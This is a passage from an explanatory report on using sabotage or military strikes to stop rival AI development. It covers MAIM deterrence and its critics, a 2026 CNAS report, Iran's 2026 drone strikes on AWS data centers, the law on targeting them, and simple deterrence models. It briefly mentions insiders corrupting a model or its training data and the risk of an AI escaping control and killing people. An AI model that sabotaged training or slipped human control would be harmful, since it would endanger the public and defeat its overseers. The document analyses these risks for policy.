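2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the model, its training data or the training run, so that the finished AI disappoints its makers.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
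4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or the two states go to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary," presumably because they expect hacking to work. Hendrycks and Khoja call AI companies' security "remarkably lax." Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If hacking failed, the data centers would still be exposed to missiles, because their size and heat make them hard to put underground.

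Starting with the milder steps gives the other government a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough. To keep escalation from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with their missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend that governments discuss in advance which kinds of AI work they would attack and how far they would go, and that they open their data centers to inspection, perhaps partly by AI to protect company secrets.

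One argument is that governments should not protect their AI projects too well. If the United States moved its chips into bunkers, China might conclude that the Americans were preparing a bid for dominance and attack before the bunkers were finished. If both countries' projects stay vulnerable, neither has to hurry. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney argues that by this reasoning a supporter of MAIM would want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a security gap left open for Chinese intelligence would also be open to other skilled hackers, some of whom would sell what they stole.

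### Unclear thresholds and hidden progress

Critics agreed that states would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence, but many doubted that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, first objects to using an intelligence recursion as the red line, the threshold that triggers an attack, because research is automated by degrees. If AI did 60 percent of a company's research one year, 80 percent the next and 95 percent the year after, a rival could hardly say when an attack became justified. By the time AI did all of it, there might be very little time left.

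Moving the red line to an earlier stage would also be hard. An AI model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so a company can get closer to a recursion without trying to. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all of this.

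Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Many laws similarly require people to be "reasonable" without defining the word, and people still mostly obey them.

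This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't deal with concealment. Everyone notices a nationwide blackout, but a recursion might begin inside a data center with no visible change outside. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake, but they say the race to superintelligence would create this danger even without their proposal. They are partly right, since China would worry about American AI even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work, which makes its rivals more nervous.

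Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to admit inspectors because they fear sabotage, but their rivals need inspectors to learn enough about what is going on inside a project to threaten sabotage convincingly. A state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or even targets unrelated to AI, but the other side would treat this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect cooperation to develop gradually, starting with what each country's spies can find out and ending with formal verification.

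Abecassis prefers to put the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can see. That would stop dangerous AI earlier but also delay some of AI's benefits. He helped draft the MIRI treaty that took this approach later the same year.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, were especially worried about false alarms. One of them, the political scientist Michael Mazarr, restates their criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and quotes their warning that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia." They thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that communication and gradual steps would make mistakes less likely than in an unmanaged race. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, which a state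 can stop and apologize for, but less so for missiles.

### Whether sabotage could stop a project

The RAND critics also doubted that the threat was credible. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja instead stress how concentrated frontier AI is. Both could be right. Interrupting one training run might require hitting only a few buildings, but keeping a superpower from training anything would require continually finding and hitting the sites that took over the work.

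Hacking has similar limits. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can restore a copy saved before the damage. According to MIRI's essay, a country's AI chips are of different kinds and belong to different organizations, so one computer worm probably couldn't destroy most of them before their operators switched off the power. Abecassis had also watched tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down, but in the exercises he had seen, even missile strikes had not yet stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small.

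Delay may be too weak a punishment to deter a state that expects to gain so much from AI. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up in response to a threat or ignores the threat and is attacked. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project costs $200 billion, that its government values success at $10 trillion, and that sabotage works nine times out of ten. The project's expected return is $1 trillion, five times its cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 98 percent of the time for the expected return to fall below the cost. This calculation leaves out the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and a cautious government might give up well before that point. But if the threat works only because the target fears a wider war, the deterrent is mainly the risk of war rather than the sabotage itself.

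Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to protect its data centers with money it could otherwise have spent on research. It might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, if it knew that rivals would attack those first. If it buried its data centers and refused every demand for transparency, its rivals would know that it was belligerent and could consider what to do next. This last inference is shaky, since a government might bury its data centers because others had threatened to bomb them, as Iran put an enrichment plant under a mountain, and outsiders could not easily distinguish fear from ambition. In practice, Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to keep racing despite the threat of attack.

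In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, arguing that retaliation is less reliable and that the victim of a cyberattack might not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that a rival disrupts a project because it fears the project, and that a training run is ruined whether or not anyone knows who was responsible. Even so, a government that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it, and anonymous sabotage by Russia could start a fight between the United States and China.

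Mazarr thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on neither side gaining from a first strike, since the other would have enough weapons left to hit back. MAIM instead requires each side to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the difference and say a better parallel is America's effort to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, which they describe as preemption. They wrote this in September 2025, and the second war with Iran began five months later, so the parallel does not suggest much stability.

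### The odds, and the case for better protection

Delaney later estimated the probability of the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney thought there was a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Delaney gave a 60 percent chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The prediction requires all three, and multiplying their probabilities gives about 25 percent.

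The same estimates imply another outcome that Delaney does not calculate. They put the chance that China carries out effective attacks at 42 percent, and in two fifths of those cases the United States does not back down. So there is about a 17 percent chance that China seriously damages American AI projects and the United States continues them anyway, which is probably the most dangerous outcome of all. China might then give up or escalate further. Delaney's list of possible attacks continues through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would disable electronics across the country. Delaney considers each step less likely than the one before.

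China could also decide to do nothing drastic. It might expect to copy or steal whatever the Americans built, doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, or believe that its nuclear missiles would protect it even from a country that had superintelligence.

Mazarr, at RAND, proposed almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja would regard such heavy protection as a possible provocation.

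The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of small steps, with AI becoming superhuman in some fields years before others. No single advance would then give either country absolute power, so neither would have a good reason to start a war over it. But if AI that builds better AI could turn a short lead into dominance within a year, China should fear a well-protected American project. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would object to Mazarr's plan for a different reason, because it protects projects that might kill everyone.

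### The CNAS report of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a prominent Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at about human level across a wide range of tasks, would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. It assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI exists or soon will.

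One of CNAS's nine recommendations is a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS also recommends talks with China about AI, a better system for tracking progress toward AGI, and programs to cushion AGI's effects on society.

Stokes considered bombing as one possible form of intervention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions," and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Stokes discussed striking the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventively, before China had finished it. He acknowledged that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between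 the two countries, and that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

At an online event on September 3, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. He compared this with an earlier generation of officials, who had learned how nuclear weapons work and then used the science to work out policy.

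The report therefore recommends only that the government study a strike, not carry one out. Armed forces plan for many wars they hope never to fight, and an exercise might well persuade officials that a strike would be a terrible idea. Still, a study that identifies buildings, weapons and the evidence needed to justify an attack is close to a war plan. Chinese officials who heard about it could reasonably move their data centers or prepare a response.

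Some of the report's findings also count against a preventive strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country might fail to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. He thinks AGI matters less to AI developers in China than to those in Silicon Valley. He also allows that AGI may emerge too gradually for anyone to observe the moment it arrives. On those assumptions, a strike would risk war over an advantage that might not materialize, and the United States would have no clear sign of when to act.

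### Reactions in China and the United States

Headlines made the report sound more aggressive than it was. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented the strikes as Stokes's advice. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed the report as an "AI hazard," a label for events that could plausibly lead to harm. AI wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

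William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking data centers because of how China "might or might not" use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness." His objection is mainly to preventive force, and it would carry less weight if China were already using an AGI to attack American computers.

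*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), used Hartung's phrase in its headline. It accused Stokes of using a technology that does not exist yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war.

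The timing was awkward because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. They were due to meet again in Washington later in September. Stokes hoped only that both sides would find those talks constructive.

### Force in RAND's 2026 strategy paper

RAND published a longer paper on US strategy in the same month. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. By his account, the paper compares seven possible strategies. Under one, called "Deterrence," the United States would stop its own frontier AI work above certain thresholds, then use every kind of national power to prevent foreign projects and, "if necessary, destroy" them. This strategy is closer to the TIME proposal than anything Stokes or Hendrycks suggested.

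RAND instead prefers a strategy called "Freedom of Action," under which the United States would spend money now on AI safety, intelligence, verification and crisis planning so that it can choose later. According to Clark, the paper's "Deterrence" strategy depends on whether governments can suppress AI projects at home and abroad. If they cannot, a country that stopped its own work would fall behind those that continued.

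Yudkowsky would add that the United States should not try to force a halt alone. If it imposed one on China, it would need bombers to do what he hopes a coalition including both countries could do mostly by pressure. Such a halt would still answer one objection to ordinary plans for striking a rival, because the United States would be giving up the same technology.

### Comparison with the TIME proposal

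| | Yudkowsky, 2023 | MAIM, 2025 | Stokes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nobody builds superintelligence | No state uses it to dominate the others | China does not get AGI first |
| Target | A GPU cluster in a country outside the agreement | Any state's bid for AI dominance | Data centers that train or run a Chinese AGI |
| Legal claim | Force under an international agreement | Self-defense against a bid for dominance | Theft of AGI would be justified because China has stolen American technology |
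| Nuclear risk | Accept some risk of a nuclear exchange | Use mild attacks first to avoid a wider war | Weigh the risk of a general war beforehand |

The proposals have different aims, so supporting one does not mean supporting another. A strike that destroyed a Chinese project but let an American one finish would not achieve Yudkowsky's aim. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow both countries to keep developing AI, as long as neither tried to leave the other helpless. By their logic, the United States is the most obvious target at present because it has the lead, so an American who approves of MAIM has to accept that China may sabotage data centers in Tennessee.

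On the law, Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act, that it can count as an act of war, and that sabotage is a proportionate defense. That would be a large change from current law, under which building a dangerous capacity is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt once governments understand the danger, as happened with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later seemed normal. They may be right, but anyone who attacks before the rules change can't use that forecast as a legal defense. Covert sabotage would be easier to defend legally than bombing, because it may not count as force.

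All three proposals could lead to nuclear war. Yudkowsky openly accepts some risk of one and explains why. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the early steps working, so the risk depends on what happens when those steps fail. Stokes leaves the question to the officials who would run the exercise. His scenario is in one respect the worst of the three, because the target is certainly a nuclear power and the attacker has offered it nothing in return. In Yudkowsky's plan, China is a partner that has accepted the same limits as the United States, and in a working version of MAIM, China keeps its own AI projects.

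A strike of the kind Stokes discusses could also set off the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. If the United States bombed Chinese data centers while its own companies continued toward AGI, China would have good reason to see the attack as a bid for dominance. China could argue that it had to destroy American data centers in self-defense, and its legal case would be much stronger than the American one because it had actually been bombed.

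## Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon data centers

Iran had already attacked commercial data centers when Stokes wrote about bombing them. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones began hitting Persian Gulf sites that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computers and storage over the internet. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented case of a deliberate military attack on commercial data centers. The attacks are the best evidence so far of how a military strike affects a large data center and the people who depend on it, though Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training an AI.

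### The strikes and the outages

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be able to cope if either zone fails. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones.

AWS (2026) kept a public log of what followed. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in one zone and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators, and the zone went offline. AWS advised customers to use the other two zones, and those already using them had few problems. About 17 hours later a second zone lost power, so anyone who had just moved there was offline again. AWS's main storage service could survive the loss of one zone but began to fail after losing two, and nobody could start new machines anywhere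 in the region. The Stack reported that AWS took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible.

The AWS region in Bahrain began to fail at almost the same time as the second UAE zone. AWS said only that a drone had struck close to one of its facilities there, and analysts disagree about whether Iran was aiming at it. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

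People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery apps. EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose own website went down, reported that the outage affected dozens of banks and businesses, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Some recovered quickly. The Dubai ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems overnight to AWS regions elsewhere, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

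The data centers themselves took far longer to recover. A second zone in Bahrain failed on March 23, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status page from Alkira, a networking company that used both regions. On April 1, Iranian missiles hit a site in Bahrain where the telecom company Batelco housed AWS equipment, Kanchwala reported in *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (2026). At the end of April, during a ceasefire, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In July, after the fighting had resumed, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles, but Aaj News found no independent confirmation (*Iran says it strikes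 Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026).

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on September 15 AWS gave up on restoring any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone hit. Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no date for restoring service there, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

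A few drones thus put large commercial sites out of use for more than six months. The delay was so long partly because Iran kept attacking, AWS had to consider the safety of repair crews, and AWS could serve most of its customers from other countries. A government in a hurry to finish an AI project would probably repair its data center faster and accept more risk to its repair crews.

### Iran's reasons and its threats

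Iranian state television said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls Iran's missiles, had launched the first strikes "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security said it was unclear how blowing up a building would identify its purpose. The IRGC has also said that it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

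Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but nobody has publicly shown that any military used its sites in the Gulf. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military bases. According to Just Security, any military use more likely involved running AI, which works faster on computers close to the fighting, than storing data. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military used the sites. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt the American technology companies that drive the US stock market, and make the war felt in daily life.

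The stated reason later changed. In April, the IRGC said it was retaliating for assassinations of Iranians and described its targets as "American intelligence companies specializing in information technology," according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July, it said it was retaliating for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

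Iran also threatened other companies by name. After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim included offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Nvidia and AWS in a list of "legitimate targets". On March 31 the IRGC threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, and missiles hit the Batelco site the next day. The IRGC also released satellite footage of Stargate, the Abu Dhabi campus planned for OpenAI, and called it a potential military target. Of the sites Iran named, Stargate is the most relevant to an AI halt because it is large enough to train frontier models.

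Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces responded on March 5 by bombing at least two of the 15 data centers in Tehran. Moffet and Travers could not establish which ones the bombs hit or how much damage they did. If their account is right, both sides had attacked data centers within the first week of the war.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

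The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, and it applies equally to a state that started a war illegally and to its victim. Its targeting rules divide all objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and they forbid attacks on civilian objects. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, but the rules bind them as customary law.

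A data center is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A site that stores intelligence or runs targeting software clearly contributes to military action, while one that holds personnel files for a government's park rangers does not. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough to make a data center a military objective, because the classification depends on how the particular building is used, or almost certainly will be used.

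Most lawyers agree that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. This rule seriously weakens Iran's legal case, because its own explanation implied that it did not yet know what the sites were used for. The reasons it gave in April and July are no better legally, since an assassination or an attack on a power plant does not show whether soldiers use a data center in Bahrain.

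The law is harder to apply when military and civilian users share a data center. Suppose a data center has 1,000 servers, 50 of which run an army's targeting software while the other 950 serve banks and hospitals. Lawyers widely agree that the whole building can then become a military objective, but they disagree about whether the attacker must count the loss of the 950 as civilian harm. The United States and Israel consider those servers part of the target, so their loss need not be counted. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many others hold that it must be.

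That matters for proportionality, the rule against attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. On either view, the attacker must count deaths and injuries from the blast and foreseeable physical harm further away, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its records. Inconvenience does not count, which excludes much of what people in the UAE experienced. A Dubai family's week without its banking app, for example, would count only if it led to something like severe hunger.

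UNIDIR says that backup copies should make no difference to whether attacking a data center offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that even a backed-up site can be a lawful target, but thinks the backups still matter when the attacker weighs that advantage against civilian harm. If an army keeps the same data at five sites, bombing one of them achieves little, so Just Security would allow less civilian harm.

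Attackers must also take feasible precautions. If hackers could cut off the army's 50 servers and leave the rest running, the attacker might have to hack them instead of bombing the data center. Moffet and Travers cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, which considers it indiscriminate to attack a mostly civilian data center to reach a few military servers when a more precise method exists. Governments must also protect their own civilians by keeping military systems away from civilian ones where they can. South Korea has a separate data center for its armed forces, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

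| | Were the Gulf sites military objectives? | If a military did use them | Judgment on Iran's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Not known | The building becomes a target, but proportionality and precautions still apply | Too few public facts for a verdict, but illegal if there was no military use |
| Moffet and Travers | No sign of it | The attack might still be indiscriminate | Likely war crimes |
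| RUSI | Iran very probably did not know | The civilian harm might still be too great | No verdict |
| UNIDIR | No public information | They could be lawful targets | No verdict |

Moffet and Travers are probably right that the strikes in the UAE were illegal, given the rule about doubt. To show that they were war crimes, a prosecutor would also have to prove what the people who ordered them knew and intended.

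The same rules would apply to a coalition enforcing a halt, and would make its strikes harder to justify even if the UN Security Council had authorized the use of force. A site training an AI for medicine and industry makes no contribution to military action, so on the ordinary tests it is a civilian object. The coalition could argue that the host government would use the finished AI as a weapon, but it would need to be nearly certain of that. The danger that Yudkowsky describes is an AI that acts on its own and kills the host's people too, which would be hard to count as a contribution to the host's military action. Just Security writes that a data center does not become a target because someone trained a military AI there in the past, so once a run had finished, the coalition would have to show that the site was still in military use.

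### Whether the attacks widened the war

Iran had been firing hundreds of drones and missiles at its Gulf neighbors since February 28, so the attacks on Amazon did not bring the UAE or Bahrain into the war. They may have led to the bombing of data centers in Tehran, but they did not prevent the spring ceasefire. By July, Iran was treating an Amazon site as a target for retaliation after a strike on a nuclear plant, and a week later it broke another brief pause in the fighting by launching ballistic missiles at American forces, according to *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (Finley, 2026). Because so much else was under attack, nobody can tell how much the attacks on data centers contributed to any of these events.

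Cloud companies can run an army's software in any country where they have data centers. UNIDIR worries that in future wars, an enemy trying to shut down that software might bomb a neutral country where it runs.

### Siting, defense and backup

AWS and its customers had prepared for fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones at once. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in any month, and the failures were independent, two particular zones would fail in the same month once every 10,000 months on average. The failures are not independent when an enemy deliberately targets both zones. AWS told its customers to keep copies in other regions, ideally in Europe.

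Data residency laws, which require certain companies to keep their data inside the country, may have barred some of them from backing it up abroad. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how such a company must either obey the law and risk losing everything to a missile, or back up to London or Frankfurt and risk heavy fines. Governments may have to change these laws. RUSI cites Ukraine in favor of spreading data across borders, because the country kept its digital public services running, and even expanded them, while Russia bombarded it.

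Opinions differ on how far the strikes set back the Gulf's plans for AI. Pure Data Centre Group paused its investments in the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease for its fifth of the 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi more than a year after announcing it, though the delay may have other causes. But Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* cites the research firm DC Byte, which found that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers had been affected. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks failed to end the region's AI plans. In September, AWS was on track to open its first Saudi region in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia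 in December* (2026). Companies seem to have become more careful about the Gulf without abandoning it.

The cheapest protection may be the air defenses that already exist. Marks points out in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Gulf states have long defended oil refineries and desalination plants, and that data centers are no more vulnerable to missiles than these sites. Governments would have to decide whether to defend data centers too or leave their protection to the owners. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that experts are also worried about sites in the United States, where the Pentagon would have little spare computing capacity in a war.

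The UAE is also considering putting data centers underground. In Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, a bunker builder estimates that this costs about twice as much as building on the surface. A concrete shelter for an average data center might cost $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. That is small compared with the price of AI chips, and ten such shelters would add about 6 percent to the $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2. Protecting the equipment that has to stay outside is harder. The first UAE zone went offline because firefighters cut the power, and an attacker who couldn't reach the chips in a bunker could attack the substation or the cooling towers.

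### How far the comparison with a halt goes

Iran gained from every hour that banks in the Gulf were offline, whereas a coalition enforcing a halt would gain only if the forbidden AI was never finished. The evidence from the Gulf is mixed on whether strikes could prevent its completion.

The data losses from the attacks are a discouraging precedent for using strikes to stop AI development. AWS permanently lost only what its customers had stored nowhere else, and an AI developer would probably have copies of its unfinished model elsewhere. A strike on a shared data center could therefore set the developer back only a few days while doing lasting harm to small businesses that had nothing to do with the AI. The law may have barred some of those businesses from keeping copies abroad.

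The evidence about hardware is better for the coalition. Careem could move its services overnight because it needed only a small share of AWS's computers and AWS had spare capacity elsewhere. A training run on 100,000 chips is harder to move because few places have that many idle chips, and even fewer would if the coalition controlled the supply. But the coalition could not count on causing damage as lasting as the damage to Amazon's data centers unless it was prepared to strike repeatedly, as Iran did.

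The attacks provide very little evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The United States does, and the data centers belonged to an American company, but the United States was already at war with Iran and had killed Iran's supreme leader. The US government therefore did not have to decide whether to go to war over a data center. In Yudkowsky's example, the Russian government would face that decision in peacetime, after an attack on its own territory.

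## Whether threats of force would make a halt more or less stable

A coalition that threatens to bomb rogue data centers is trying to deter anyone from building one. Whether the threat works depends on what a government expects to happen if it cheats, and a simple model shows which expectations matter most.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a forbidden AI in secret. If nobody stops it, it gains G. If the coalition bombs the site in time, it gains nothing and loses C, which includes the money, the chips and the humiliation. Let d be the chance that the coalition detects the project in time, and f the chance that it strikes once it knows. The government's expected gain is (1 − d·f) × G and its expected loss is d·f × C. The threat deters it if the loss is larger, which simplifies to:

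d·f > G/(G + C)

If G and C are equal, d·f has to exceed 0.5. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | G compared with C | d | f | d·f | Must exceed | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant coalition | Equal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| Firm coalition | Equal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Firm coalition, well-hidden site | Equal | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.50 | No |
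| Firm coalition, larger prize | Three times as large | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.75 | No |
| Nuclear-armed target | Equal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | No |

Deterrence can fail if either the coalition's intelligence or its perceived resolve is weak, even if the other is strong. If the chance of detection, d, were 0.4 and the gain from cheating, G, equaled the loss from being struck, C, even a coalition that always struck the sites it detected would not deter anyone.

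G and C are the government's own estimates. A leader who expects AI to bring lasting dominance might put G at fifty times C, and d·f would then have to exceed 98 percent. Threats are more likely to work against governments that expect moderate benefits, though the coalition could probably also persuade those governments to comply by offering supervised access to existing AI.

The model leaves out the possibility that the AI kills everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that risk may deter states very little. In its account of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π) × D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. With π at 0.1 and I at 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the necessary prize from 100 to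 910, so fear of retaliation deters a first strike. In a race to AGI, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival's AI could cause the same catastrophe. A threat of force against every forbidden project would add a loss that falls only on the state that builds.

### The case that threats stabilize a halt

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines when a shift in military power leads to preventive war. It shows that if rivals can see perfectly whether a state is investing in new weapons, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. A very large AI campus comes fairly close to this condition, since it takes a year or more to build and is visible in satellite images. Yudkowsky's argument that clear warnings prevent miscalculation is therefore most convincing for such sites.

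Threats could also reassure the coalition's own members. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a game between two states. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose the coalition's threats reduced the value of racing by 1.5 points. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too, because 2.5 is less than 3. A state that expected its rival to race would still race, because 0.5 is more than 0. Whether this penalty is enough therefore depends on whether members believe it will restrain everyone else.

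Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is less attractive than those numbers suggest, because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Any penalty above 1 point would then be enough to deter racing, whatever a state expected its rival to do. They add that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small violations, but their example is severe economic sanctions, which might impose such a penalty without bombing.

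### Hiding, hurrying and calling a bluff

The same threats give governments a reason to hide their chips. Any penalty does this for governments that cheat, but the prospect of bombing does it for honest ones too, because they might lose a lawful data center by mistake. Suppose a stronger threat raised f from 0.5 to 0.7, but governments responded by burying and dispersing their chips, which lowered d from 0.8 to 0.55. The product would fall from 0.40 to 0.385, leaving the coalition slightly worse off than before. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines, which would help among members but would not bind non-parties.

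A government that has decided to cheat also has a reason to hurry. Suppose each day of a training run carries a 1 percent chance that the coalition finds and destroys the site. A 100-day run would have a 63 percent chance of being destroyed. With four times as many chips, the run would take 25 days and the chance would fall to 22 percent, too low to deter a government for which G equals C. A larger site is easier to find, and if that raised the daily chance to 4 percent, hurrying would gain nothing. But a government that already had many ordinary data centers could switch them to the forbidden run without building anything new. A government in a hurry might also skip safety tests, which would make the AI more dangerous.

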